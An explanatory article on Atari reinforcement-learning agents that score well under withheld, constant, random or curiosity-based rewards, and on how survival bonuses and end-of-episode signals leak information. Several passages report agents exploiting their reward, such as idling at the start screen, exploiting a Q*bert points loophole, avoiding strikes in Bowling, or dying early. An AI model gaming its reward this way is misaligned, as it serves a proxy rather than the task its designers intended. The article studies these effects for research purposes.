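# Atari games where agents score well with little or no informative reward

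## Atari scores, rewards and the question of noise tolerance

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, have been a standard test of such agents for more than a decade, with changes in the game's score as the reward. Several experiments have withheld the score during training or replaced it with an unrelated number, and some of the agents still scored well. Those results complicate the separate claim that reinforcement learning tolerates noisy rewards, because researchers have tested that claim on Atari games too.

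### The Arcade Learning Environment

Most of this work runs on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) as a platform for evaluating general agents rather than agents built for one game. It wraps an emulator, a program that imitates the console. At each step the agent gets a screen image of 210 by 160 pixels and chooses one of 18 actions (nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button). The ALE returns the next image and a reward equal to the change in the score. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Atari is a practical choice because the games are complex enough to test perception, control and delayed reward, but need little enough computation to simulate for millions of steps.

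Several conventions govern how the learner interacts with the emulator, and some of them change the information in the reward. The mildest is frame skipping, in which the software repeats each chosen action for four frames, so the agent makes about 15 decisions per second of play. Most agents also receive the last few images stacked together, since one image does not show which way a ball is moving.

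Because of reward clipping, the "true" reward in an Atari experiment is often already a coarse version of the score. Point values differ enormously from game to game, so DQN (the deep Q-network, a 2015 agent that made Atari famous as a testbed) kept only the sign of each reward, turning every reward into -1, 0 or 1. Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that this makes a reward of 1 indistinguishable from a reward of 1,000. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) report in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that agents playing Bowling learn to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time, because the large reward for a run of strikes is clipped to a single point.

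An episode is one playthrough, from reset to finish, and in many games the player can lose several lives before the finish. DQN's training episodes ended at every lost life, but Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommend ending them only when the game is over. Popular software libraries still have different defaults. Castro found the life-loss option off in Dopamine and Gymnasium and on in CleanRL and Stable Baselines3, and showed that it can change DQN's results considerably. The end-of-episode signal (the "done" flag, which marks that no further reward will follow) carries information about how the game is going, regardless of the reward. Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AtariBench*, met a related problem when they tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, on 20 games. If episodes end when the player runs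 out of lives, a short instruction to survive can change both the length of the game and the reward, so they fixed every run at 30 seconds.

The last convention is sticky actions, where the environment repeats the previous action with probability 25% at each time step, whatever the agent has just chosen. The original console had no source of randomness, so the same button presses from the start always produce the same game. Machado and colleagues exploited this with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of actions and replays it. Without sticky actions, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN. With them, the Brute's average fell to 308 and DQN's to 3,123. The Brute's first score was real, but it was not evidence that the algorithm could react to the screen, and only a test under changed conditions could show whether it did.

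### Policies, returns and PPO

A policy is a rule that assigns, in each situation, a probability to every available action. Random play is the policy that gives them all the same probability. A return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives 100 steps later (under seven seconds of play) counts for about 0.37 of a point now. Agents typically train on this discounted sum, but researchers judge them by the game score, which is the undiscounted total.

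Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The best known on Atari is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, a fast reimplementation of the Atari games, still take it as their standard baseline. The agent plays for a while under its current policy. A value function, which the agent learns alongside the policy, predicts the return from each situation, and the gap between the return that followed an action and the prediction is that action's advantage, $A_t$. The method then nudges the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

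$$\mathbb{E}\left[A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. What PPO adds is a limit on how much the learner can gain by moving the probabilities far on a single batch of play.

The policy learns only from differences between returns. If every action in a situation leads to the same expected return, the advantages average out to zero and the updates push the policy in no consistent direction. A reward of zero has this effect, and so does any constant reward in a game that never ends. If the game can end, a constant reward can still make returns differ, because a longer game collects more of it.

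### What counts as a good score

Raw scores are hard to compare, since 30 points is respectable in Breakout and worthless in Seaquest. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score, which Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, write as

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

Random play gets 0 and the human reference player gets 1, or 100%.

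In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The table in *Atari-5* (2022) lists scores of 1.72 for random play and 30.5 for the human. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a PPO agent that learned from the console's memory rather than the screen scored 27.5 after 10 million steps. Its human-normalised score is (27.5 − 1.72) / (30.5 − 1.72) = 25.78 / 28.78, or about 90%. In the same experiment, Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the weights of a network directly. The best of five attempts scored 51.2, a human-normalised score of 172%. This is comfortably "superhuman", even though no reward-driven training shaped the network's weights.

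An agent needs to hit at most 31 bricks to reach 100% of the "human" score in Breakout, because each brick is worth at least one point. The "human" is the games tester whom DQN's developers employed for their 2015 paper. Those scores are still in use, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses them as fixed references for 26 games. Toromanoff and colleagues call this player a beginner and offer world records as an alternative. The Breakout record is 864, roughly 30 times the human score on the normalised scale. Across the 58 games with a known record, the median record is about 4,400% of "human". Rainbow, a well-regarded successor to DQN, had a median of about 200% on the usual scale, but only 4.2% on a scale where random play is 0% and the world record is 100%. Badia and colleagues accept that the baseline may understate what people can do, but defend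 it as a mark of reasonable performance. That seems fair, provided "human level" is not taken to mean mastery.

The same multiple of the random-play score can also give very different percentages, because the gap between random play and the human reference varies so much from game to game. In tests without sticky actions, DQN scored 1,397 in Seaquest, some 20 times the random-play score of 68.4 but only 3% on a scale where the human reference is 42,054.7. Twenty times random play in Breakout would be 34.4 points, or 114%. In Atlantis, the standard table lists random play at 12,850 and the human at 29,028, but Toromanoff and colleagues measured random play at 22,188 under their own settings, which would be 58% on the standard scale.

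*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) identifies Breakout, Boxing and Krull as relatively easy games whose very high normalised scores inflate the mean. It therefore reports the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results. For agents trained without the true reward, per-game scores are safer than any average, because a strong mean may come from two or three games in which merely staying alive earns points.

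### Atari in 2025 and 2026

Most of the agents in the experiments on missing rewards are old by the standards of the field, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. Agent57 passed the human baseline on all 57 standard games in 2020, though it needed 78 billion frames to do so in Skiing. Later work has tried to get agents to learn from less play. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* reports an interquartile mean of 96% of human level on Atari 100K, a version of the test that allows an agent just under two hours of play per game. Castro describes a general sense that the benchmark is "saturated", but argues that it is still useful for finding out why agents behave as they do, which is roughly how experiments with altered rewards use it.

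Although the ALE is saturated, Delfosse and colleagues call it "far from being solved", because agents with superhuman totals often depend on narrow visual cues and fail when someone simplifies the game. They also call it the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning. In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado's *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* set a new best on ten games that demand long exploration or planning, among agents that learn from a single stream of play. The largest gains were in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Fu and colleagues compared PPO agents, each trained for one game, with general-purpose vision-language models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 (both since superseded), and the PPO agents came first in 14 of 16 games.

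None of this ageing affects a comparison between two versions of the same agent that differ only in their training signal.

### Four training signals and one inference

The signals that matter are easiest to tell apart at a single moment, say when the agent's ball breaks a brick in Breakout.

| Training signal | What the learner receives at that moment | Connection to the score |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1, after clipping | Direct |
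| Noisy reward | Usually 1, sometimes another value | Weakened |
| Uninformative reward | 0, a constant or the result of a coin toss, exactly as if the ball had missed | None |
| No reward | Nothing from the game's score; perhaps a number the agent computes for itself | None by design |

The noise rate is the probability that the agent receives another value in place of the true reward. For some kinds of noise, a high enough rate makes the reward uninformative, so there is no sharp boundary between noisy and uninformative rewards.

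Uninformative reward and no reward are similar but test different things. With an uninformative reward, the usual algorithm runs unchanged on a signal that tells it nothing about the task, so this is the natural control for an experiment on noise. A reward-free agent generally pursues some other goal. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, for example, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own prediction errors, and used the extrinsic reward, which the game supplies, only for evaluation. If such an agent scores well, pursuing the other goal happens to lead to points in that game. A search that generates many random networks and uses the score only to pick the best one is a borderline case, because it does use the true reward, though very sparingly.

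"Uninformative" describes only the reward, and other signals that reach the learner can still be informative. Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal from their main experiments because it can "leak information about the true reward function".

Now suppose an agent trains on a noisy reward and keeps 90% of the score it would have had with the true one. It is tempting to conclude that the algorithm tolerates noise. Whether it does depends on a number that this comparison leaves out, as two invented games show:

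| | True reward | Noisy reward | Uninformative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 100 | 90 | 85 |
| Game B | 100 | 90 | 5 |

In Game B the true reward is responsible for 95 points, and the agent kept 85 of them under noise. That is good evidence of noise tolerance. In Game A the true reward is responsible for only 15 points, and the agent kept 5. Most of the 90 would have been there with no usable reward at all, and two thirds of what the reward did contribute has gone. In general the share that survives is

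$$\frac{S_\text{noisy} - S_\text{uninformative}}{S_\text{true} - S_\text{uninformative}},$$

where $S$ is the true game score after each kind of training. The denominator is the agent's reward dependence in that game. When it is close to zero the fraction means very little, because ordinary variation between training runs will swamp it.

A high score under noisy reward is evidence of noise tolerance only if the agent would have scored lower without the reward. The human-normalised score does not show whether it would have, because zero on that scale is the score of random play, and an agent trained on an uninformative reward may score far above that.

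The source of an agent's points matters when a claim of noise tolerance is applied to a task where the reward is the learner's only information about what to do. Someone who only wants a good Breakout player can ignore it. A result like Game A's shows that the game is a poor test of noise tolerance, not that the algorithm is fragile. This is usually because the agent has some other source of information, which the experimenter has to identify for each game.

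## Agents paid only to stay alive

Burda and colleagues remark that in some Atari games, an agent that never receives the game's score can still score highly if it gets a reward of +1 for each step it stays alive and 0 when it dies. Their example is Breakout, where an agent that survives longer breaks more bricks. They make the point in passing and give no scores for such an agent.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) report scores for an agent rewarded only for staying alive in an appendix to *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. The paper's main subject is D-REX, a method that learns a reward from mediocre demonstrations. D-REX imitates the demonstrator, mixes more and more random actions into the imitation, and trains a network to give the less random play a higher reward. A squashing function keeps the learned reward positive. Brown and colleagues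 worried that this alone might explain their results, since any positive reward at each step rewards an agent for staying alive. To check, they trained a PPO agent on a reward of +1 at every step, with the same setup and 50 million frames of play per game.

| Game | +1 at every step | Demonstrator (average) | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,583.5 | 1,524 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 68.85 | 34.5 | 94.7 |
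| Enduro | 0 | 85.5 | 247.9 |
| Pong | -5.3 | 3.7 | -9.5 |
| Q*bert | 17,073.75 | 770 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 1 | 524 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 624 | 538.5 | 1,122.5 |

The demonstrators are PPO agents that Brown and colleagues trained on the true score and stopped early. The survival agent beat them in four of the seven games. It scored 68.85 in Breakout, a human-normalised score of 233%, but did worse than random play in Seaquest. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert it reached about three quarters of the D-REX score without any demonstrations. Brown and colleagues conclude that D-REX learns more than a bonus for living longer, because D-REX scored higher than the survival agent in every game except Pong. That seems right, but without this control a reader would have credited the demonstrations with all of D-REX's score in those three games.

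If the setup really was identical, these figures are the best of three training runs. The D-REX agent also exploited a known loophole in Q*bert that gives almost unlimited points, and the survival agent may have found it too. More importantly, the table has no column for PPO fully trained on the true score, so it doesn't show how much performance depends on that reward. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) reports average scores of 339 in Breakout, 6,309 in Seaquest and 19.7 in Pong for DQN trained on the true reward. DQN is a different algorithm and was trained on four times as many frames, but the comparison suggests that an agent rewarded only for survival gets something like a fifth of a good Breakout score and none of a good Seaquest score.

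### Why a constant reward is not neutral

Suppose the agent gets $c$ at every step and the game has $T$ steps left. The return is

$$G = c + \gamma c + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

Surviving one more step adds $c\gamma^T$ to the return, so a positive $c$ rewards long games, a negative $c$ rewards dying quickly, and $c = 0$ favors neither.

With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is 18.2 for an agent with 20 steps to live (just over a second of play), 63.4 for 100 steps and 99.3 for 500, and it can never exceed 100. So the agent has a strong reason to avoid dying in the next few seconds but almost no reason to prefer a ten-minute game to a one-minute game. Avoiding immediate death is enough in Breakout, because an agent that always saves the next ball will play for a long time.

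If episodes never end for the learner, the return is $c/(1-\gamma)$ (100 in this example) whatever the agent does, so PPO has nothing to learn from.

The end-of-episode signal affects only one part of the learner's calculation, the estimate of what an action was worth. Normally the learner adds the reward to the discounted value of the next situation, which for a player in no danger gives 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. At a step flagged as the end, the learner leaves out the second term, so the estimate is just the last reward (1, or 0 in the version that Burda and colleagues describe). An action that loses the game therefore looks about 100 points worse than one that does not. If the reward were always zero, the omitted term would also be zero and the flag would make no difference.

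Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, treat this as a hidden choice of reward. The end of an episode is equivalent to an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it collects zero for ever. If it collected $b$ per step there instead, the total would be

$$G = \frac{c - \gamma^T (c-b)}{1-\gamma},$$

so the length of the game matters only through the difference between $c$ and $b$. Most software sets $b$ to zero without anyone having decided on it.

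Random rewards also encourage survival if their average is positive. When a coin toss sets each step's reward to 0 or 1, the agent gains half a point per step on average and so benefits from staying alive, but this incentive disappears if the values are -1 and 1. Noise added to a true reward can encourage survival in the same way. Algorithms that learn from recorded play can develop a similar preference because they estimate the value of unfamiliar actions pessimistically.

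Robotics researchers use the effect on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), on robot locomotion, includes a constant positive reward at each step to discourage early termination. Kostrikov and colleagues found the same effect, unintended, in GAIL, a popular method of imitation learning. In GAIL, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a move came from the expert, and the agent receives $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative. They replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for every move, so the agent received about 0.69 at every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls, this agent scored about 1,000, which was a third of the expert's score and more than an agent achieved by directly copying the expert's actions. Hopper's own reward includes a point for each step upright and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps,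 so a robot that only kept its balance would score about 1,000. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a good result is hard to credit to the learned reward when any positive reward would have been enough.

A constant negative reward can make agents look equally skilled when the task is to finish quickly. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents completed some simple tasks with the discriminator stuck at 0.5, because reaching the goal ended the penalties.

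### How score relates to time alive

Whether survival brings points depends on the rules of the game.

| Game | Time and score | Longest possible game | Score in that game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Returning the ball breaks bricks | Never miss the ball | High, up to a ceiling of 864 |
| Freeway | The clock ends every game after 2 minutes 16 seconds | Any play at all | Unaffected by the constant |
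| Pong | Only the end of a rally scores | One endless rally | 0 |
| Seaquest, Enduro | An idle player can survive indefinitely | Do nothing | About 0 |
| Skiing | Time counts against the player | Stop on the slope | Very low |

Breakout suits a survival agent very well because keeping the ball in play is nearly the same as scoring. According to *IxDRL* (2023), the player has five lives and loses one whenever the ball gets past the paddle. Survival and scoring diverge at high scores. Roderick and colleagues describe the best strategy as breaking through at the side of the wall, so that the ball bounces around above the bricks. This scores many points quickly, but an agent rewarded for each step it survives benefits only because the ball stays away from the paddle for a while. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) reports that no episode scored above 864, because the game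 supplies only two walls of bricks, and surviving after both are cleared adds no points.

Even in Breakout, an agent can survive without playing, because the ball does not appear until the player presses fire. Some of the rewards that Brown and colleagues learned gave a small positive amount for being alive, and the agent would sometimes stay at the start screen to collect it. They fixed this by adding recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them below every other demonstration. Much Atari training software prevents this behavior by pressing fire automatically at the start of an episode. In Seaquest and Enduro, an agent can still survive without playing, and Brown and colleagues give this as the reason for the scores of 1 and 0. In practice, a time limit ends such games. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) gives the limit for Breakout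 in the Gym library as 108,000 frames, which is half an hour of play.

In Freeway the player steers a chicken across a busy road and gets a point for each crossing. A car knocks the chicken back but does not kill it, so every game lasts about 2,040 decisions regardless of how the agent plays. A constant reward per decision, whether positive or negative, therefore gives every policy the same total. A good score under constant reward would need some other explanation.

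A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points. An agent rewarded only for surviving therefore learns to return the ball, but it also has a reason not to win points, since they bring the end closer too. The -5.3 in the table from Brown and colleagues fits this, since it is a defeat but far better than random play, which loses nearly every point. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) saw similar behavior when they fitted a reward only to play from the beginning of training. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

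In Skiing, taking longer worsens the score, which is the time to get down the slope plus five seconds for each missed gate. The true reward is therefore already close to a negative constant at each step. An agent given a reward of -1 per step would learn to ski fast and ignore the gates, while one given +1 would learn to stop.

### Lost lives as episode ends

Many agents get the end-of-episode signal several times per game because their software treats each lost life as the end of an episode. This makes a large difference for an agent rewarded for surviving, since discounting gives little weight to events far in the future, such as the end of a long game.

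Suppose each ball in Breakout lasts about 200 steps, and the agent is on the first of its five balls and will miss it in 10 steps unless it moves. If a lost life counts as an end, missing the ball is worth 9.6 and saving it, which adds 200 steps, is worth 87.9. If only the end of the game counts, the agent has 810 steps left if it misses and 1,010 if it saves the ball. Both are worth almost 100, and they differ by only 0.025. Counting a lost life as an end therefore makes the incentive to save the ball about 3,000 times larger.

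An agent without the extra flags can still learn from its last ball, because missing that ball ends the game. The screen looks nearly the same on every ball, so what the agent learns may well carry over to the first four.

Roderick and colleagues tested the extra flags on DQN with the true reward. In Breakout, the agent with the flags improved much faster. The other agent caught up about halfway through training, but its scores varied more. In Seaquest, the agent with the flags was well ahead throughout. They attribute the benefit to almost all Atari rewards being positive, so that an end always means lost reward. They name Pong as an exception, because conceding a point there gives a reward of −1. They call the flags "strong additional information" and warn that a real-world robot would not have it.

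*Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) describes a variant in which the game continues after a lost life, but the learner's records mark the episode as over. A comparison on three games concluded that results with this variant are not comparable to results without it. So two agents trained on "the true reward" may have had quite different amounts of information, as may two agents trained on a constant reward.

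### Keeping the signal from the learner

Anyone who wants to show that an agent learned its goal from another source has to deal with this leak. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on human judgements alone. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network learned a reward from those choices, and the agent trained on that reward. Christiano and colleagues found that the conditions for ending an episode "encode information about the task even when the reward function is not observable", so they hid them. In Atari, they hid both lost lives and the end of the game, so the agent experienced one continuous episode even though the emulator still restarted. (Their list of standard Atari settings also includes lost lives as episode ends, which is hard to reconcile with this.) In the simulated robot tasks, where a fall would normally end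 the episode, they let it continue and added a penalty that the agent had to learn about.

They also ran versions in which a program, rather than a person, picked the clip with more points. In these versions, they replaced the end of the game with a penalty in every game except Pong, presumably because a clip in which the agent dies doesn't necessarily contain fewer points. They blacked out the score on the screen, along with the speedometer in Enduro and the count of remaining enemies in Beam Rider.

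The method had a particular reason to need this. It models the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the summed rewards in the two clips. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes nothing here, since the clips are equally long and the extra factor cancels. The judgements therefore fit equally well whether the learned rewards are all positive or all negative. If the agent could see episodes end, that arbitrary constant would push it towards caution or towards a quick death. With the ends hidden, the constant does no harm.

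Agents trained on the program's judgements scored 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough comparisons. The survival agent that Brown and colleagues trained two years later scored 69. The algorithms differ, so the scores are not directly comparable. But if Christiano and colleagues had left the signal in, a score of 50 would have been weak evidence that the comparisons had taught the agent to play.

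Burda and colleagues also hid the end-of-game signal from their agents. Their value estimate continues past death into the opening screen of the next game, so death is an ordinary transition. An agent therefore learns nothing from a constant reward, although one with another goal may still avoid dying, as their curiosity-driven agents did.

Kostrikov and colleagues kept the signal and let the discriminator learn its value. To show what goes wrong otherwise, they describe a task where the expert reaches a goal in two steps. An agent with an always-positive reward can take the first step, go back, take it again and then finish. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this detour earns less reward than going straight to the goal only if the reward for the first step is less than about 2% of the reward for the last one. With a perfectly trained discriminator it would be about 63%, so the agent does better by taking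 the detour. Their remedy is an extra input that marks the absorbing state, so the discriminator can learn from the demonstrations whether experts end up there and reward the agent accordingly. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible, the always-positive reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. With the extra input, the agent learned quickly.

### Survival from a taste for the predictable

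An agent can also learn to survive with no reward for surviving and no end-of-episode signal. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewarded agents for avoiding surprise. The agent keeps a statistical model of the situations it has met so far in the episode, and its reward for each new situation $s$ is $\log p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the probability the model gives $s$. Familiar situations therefore bring higher rewards than unusual ones.

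In a small version of Tetris, this is enough to teach an agent the game. New pieces keep filling the board, so the agent has to clear rows to keep it looking the same. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and did not die, matching an agent trained directly on a penalty for dying. In two scenarios from the shooter *Doom*, agents learned to dodge fireballs. Agents that sought novelty got worse over time in both games.

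The end-of-episode signal was a problem here. In *Doom*, the agents died as soon as they could because a restart took them back to a familiar scene, so Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In *Tetris*, agents could end the game early by piling pieces into one tower, so after each failure the board was cleared and the episode continued. The derivation above suggests another reason for agents to end the game early. The *Tetris* reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so an extra step can never raise the total.

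The same issue arises in the most direct formal treatment. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, starts from the probability that an agent is still alive after a given number of steps, and derives the reward

$$r_t = \log P(\text{alive at } t+1 \mid s_t).$$

This reward is zero when the agent is perfectly safe and negative when it is at risk. It encourages survival because it is summed over a fixed number of steps, which prevents the agent from escaping the penalties by dying. Yoshida tested it only in a nine-square grid where the agent had to keep a battery charged.

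Avoiding surprise fails where nothing happens unless the agent acts. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) put a surprise-avoiding agent in a static maze, and it learned to stand still, much like the idle survivor in Seaquest. Berseth and colleagues expected poor results on most Atari games for this reason. They measured how much their agent reduced the variety of situations compared with random play, and how much a novelty-seeking agent increased it. The reduction was far larger than the increase in Assault and somewhat larger in Space Invaders, but smaller in Gravitar and Berzerk. They do not report scores for these games, but they describe the Assault agent as hiding on the left of the screen and shooting ships well.

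## Curiosity-driven agents on 48 Atari games

Burda and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching situations that a learned model predicted badly, whereas Berseth and colleagues, a year later and on a much smaller scale, rewarded agents for avoiding surprise. Burda and colleagues hid the score and the end of the game from the agents during training and used the score only to evaluate them. They tested 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and the agents scored higher than random play in roughly 70% of the Atari games.

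### A reward for prediction errors

This kind of reward is called curiosity. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) developed the version used here in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. In that paper, an agent with no other reward got through a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

At each step, an embedding network $\phi$ turns the current screen $x_t$ into a list of 512 numbers. The agent chooses an action $a_t$. A second network, the forward model $f$, takes the embedding and the action and predicts the 512 numbers for the next screen. The game then carries out the action, and the embedding network processes the screen that actually follows. The agent's reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the result:

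$$r_t = \lVert f(\phi(x_t), a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

If the embedding had only two numbers, a prediction of (0.2, 0.9) and a result of (0.5, 0.5) would give a reward of 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

The forward model trains on the same transitions, so its error on frequent ones falls, and so does the reward they give. The agent gets more reward by going to places it has seldom visited or places with complicated dynamics. Burda and colleagues start from a more general quantity, the surprisal $-\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$, which is large when the model assigned a low probability to the observed transition. If the model predicts a normal distribution with fixed variance, the surprisal is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant.

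The agent's reward is a squared error, which is never negative, so an agent that could see its games end would also be rewarded for staying alive. Because the ends are hidden, any caution the agents learn has to come from what they can expect to see after dying.

### Four ways to embed the screen

The forward model could predict the next image directly, without an embedding. Pathak and colleagues illustrate the problem with this approach using an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict the position of every leaf, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves don't affect it. The researchers wanted an embedding that keeps only what the agent can control or what can affect it.

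Burda and colleagues list three properties that an embedding should have. It should be compact, with few numbers and little irrelevant detail. It should be sufficient, containing all the important information. And it should be stable, because if the embedding changes during training, the reward for the same event changes too. They tried four embeddings, none of which is certain to have all three properties.

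| Embedding | What the network does | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Nothing; the forward model predicts the image | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random features | Applies random weights that never change | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Inverse dynamics | Learns to tell which action led from one screen to the next | No | Yes | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder | Learns to compress the screen and reconstruct it | No | Yes | Yes |

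The inverse-dynamics network learns only what helps it identify the action. That should filter out the leaves, but it may also filter out things that matter later even though the agent cannot affect them immediately.

On eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros., agents that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the prediction error. Autoencoder features did no better than random features or inverse dynamics and were somewhat unstable. The test on all 48 Atari games therefore compared only random features and inverse dynamics. Inverse dynamics did better in only slightly more than half of the games (55%, or about 26).

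The success of random features surprised Burda and colleagues. They suggest that the forward model's task is easier when its target stays fixed, and that Atari screens are simple enough for a random network to preserve the important information. Learned features had an advantage in new surroundings, however. When agents trained on the first level of Super Mario Bros. moved to the second, both random and learned inverse dynamics features helped, but only the inverse dynamics features helped on the third level, which has a night-time color scheme.

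A network with random weights contains no information about any game, so agents trained with random features must score points because of some relation between the score and how predictable the screen is.

### The training setup

The agents learned with PPO on 128 copies of a game at once and received only the next screen from the emulator. Prediction errors shrink as the forward model improves, so the agents divided the curiosity reward by a running estimate of how much the returns varied to keep the reward from fading.

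Each result is an average of three runs with different random seeds, which is few for games where luck matters, so a single run can strongly affect the average. In an additional experiment, agents trained on the game's reward plus a small amount of curiosity averaged 416 points in Venture, with a standard error of 416. One run at 1,248 points and two at zero would give those figures.

### How good the scores were

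In the main text, Burda and colleagues report that inverse-dynamics agents outscored random play in 75% of the 48 games (36) and random-feature agents in 70% (34). The appendix gives about 71% (34) and 67% (32) for most of training. Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019), who used the results as a baseline in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, count 34 of 47 games for inverse dynamics and 36 for random features, which reverses the order. Differences of this size can easily arise if the agents' scores are close to random play's in several games.

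Chance does not explain the overall result. If every game were a fair coin toss, 36 or more wins out of 48 would happen about once in 2,800 tries, and 32 or more about once in 70. But random play is a weak baseline. Its joystick movements largely cancel out, so in many games the player stays near its starting point, and a policy may do better just by moving more consistently. An agent that scored 100 points in Seaquest would count as a win because random play scores 68.4, but its human-normalised score would be less than 0.1%.

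Hansen and colleagues converted the curiosity results to human-normalised scores and compared them with those of a DQN agent trained on the true reward for 10 million steps.

| Agent (47 games) | Median | Mean | Games above random play | Games at human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, inverse dynamics | 8.5% | 24.5% | 34 | 5 |
| Curiosity, random features | 7.3% | 29.0% | 36 | 6 |
| DQN, 10 million steps | 9.9% | 28.1% | 41 | 7 |

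In half of the games, the curious agents closed less than a tenth of the gap between random play and the human reference. The means are about three to four times as high as the medians because a few games contribute most of the total. The agents reached human level in five or six games. Burda and colleagues write that the scores are in some cases comparable to those of agents trained on the reward. This is true of DQN early in training, which the curious agents nearly match on every measure in the table, but not of a strong agent in a typical game, since Rainbow's median is more than twenty times as high.

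The paper shows its per-game results only as curves, although Burda and colleagues also released the raw scores behind the comparison on Super Mario Bros. and eight Atari games. Song, Wang and colleagues (2019) reran the curiosity method on 18 games and report numerical results in *Mega-Reward*. Unlike the original agents, theirs could not see the score and had an extra input that marked the parts of the screen they controlled. The table compares this rerun with the survival agent of Brown and colleagues and the DQN agent of Roderick and colleagues.

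| Game | Curiosity, rerun | +1 at every step | DQN, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 145.3 | 68.85 | 339 |
| Seaquest | 422.2 | 1 | 6,309 |
| Pong | -8.2 | -5.3 | 19.7 |

The algorithms and amounts of training differ, so only large gaps between scores are informative. In Breakout, the curiosity agent reached 43% of the DQN score and about five times the human reference, so a Breakout score above 100 is not evidence that an agent has used the game's reward. In Seaquest, the curiosity agent scored far higher than the survival agent but reached only 7% of the DQN score. In Beam Rider, the survival agent did better, scoring 5,583.5 against 864 for the rerun.

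Other groups have found that scores rise without the game's reward. *Noisy Agents* (2020) compared several intrinsic rewards on 20 Atari games, including prediction-error curiosity and a new reward for failing to predict the game's sounds. The new reward gave clearly better scores than the others in 15 games. It did poorly in Freeway, where the sounds did not reflect events in the game.

### Why curiosity works in Breakout

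A game of Breakout starts with a complete wall of 108 bricks, which the forward model has trained on thousands of times. Each broken brick changes the wall and the path of later bounces, so an agent that keeps playing soon reaches patterns it has rarely or never seen. The forward model makes larger prediction errors on these patterns, which increases the agent's curiosity reward. To reach them, the agent has to hit the ball at the bricks, which also scores points in the game.

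When the agent loses its last ball, the game returns to the full wall and the familiar opening, which earns little curiosity reward. This is enough to make the agent avoid dying, even though it gets no penalty for dying and no signal that the game is over. Burda and colleagues found that their agents generally avoided dying for this reason. Curiosity therefore produces some of the same behavior as a reward for staying alive, but this effect would disappear if every new game began somewhere unfamiliar.

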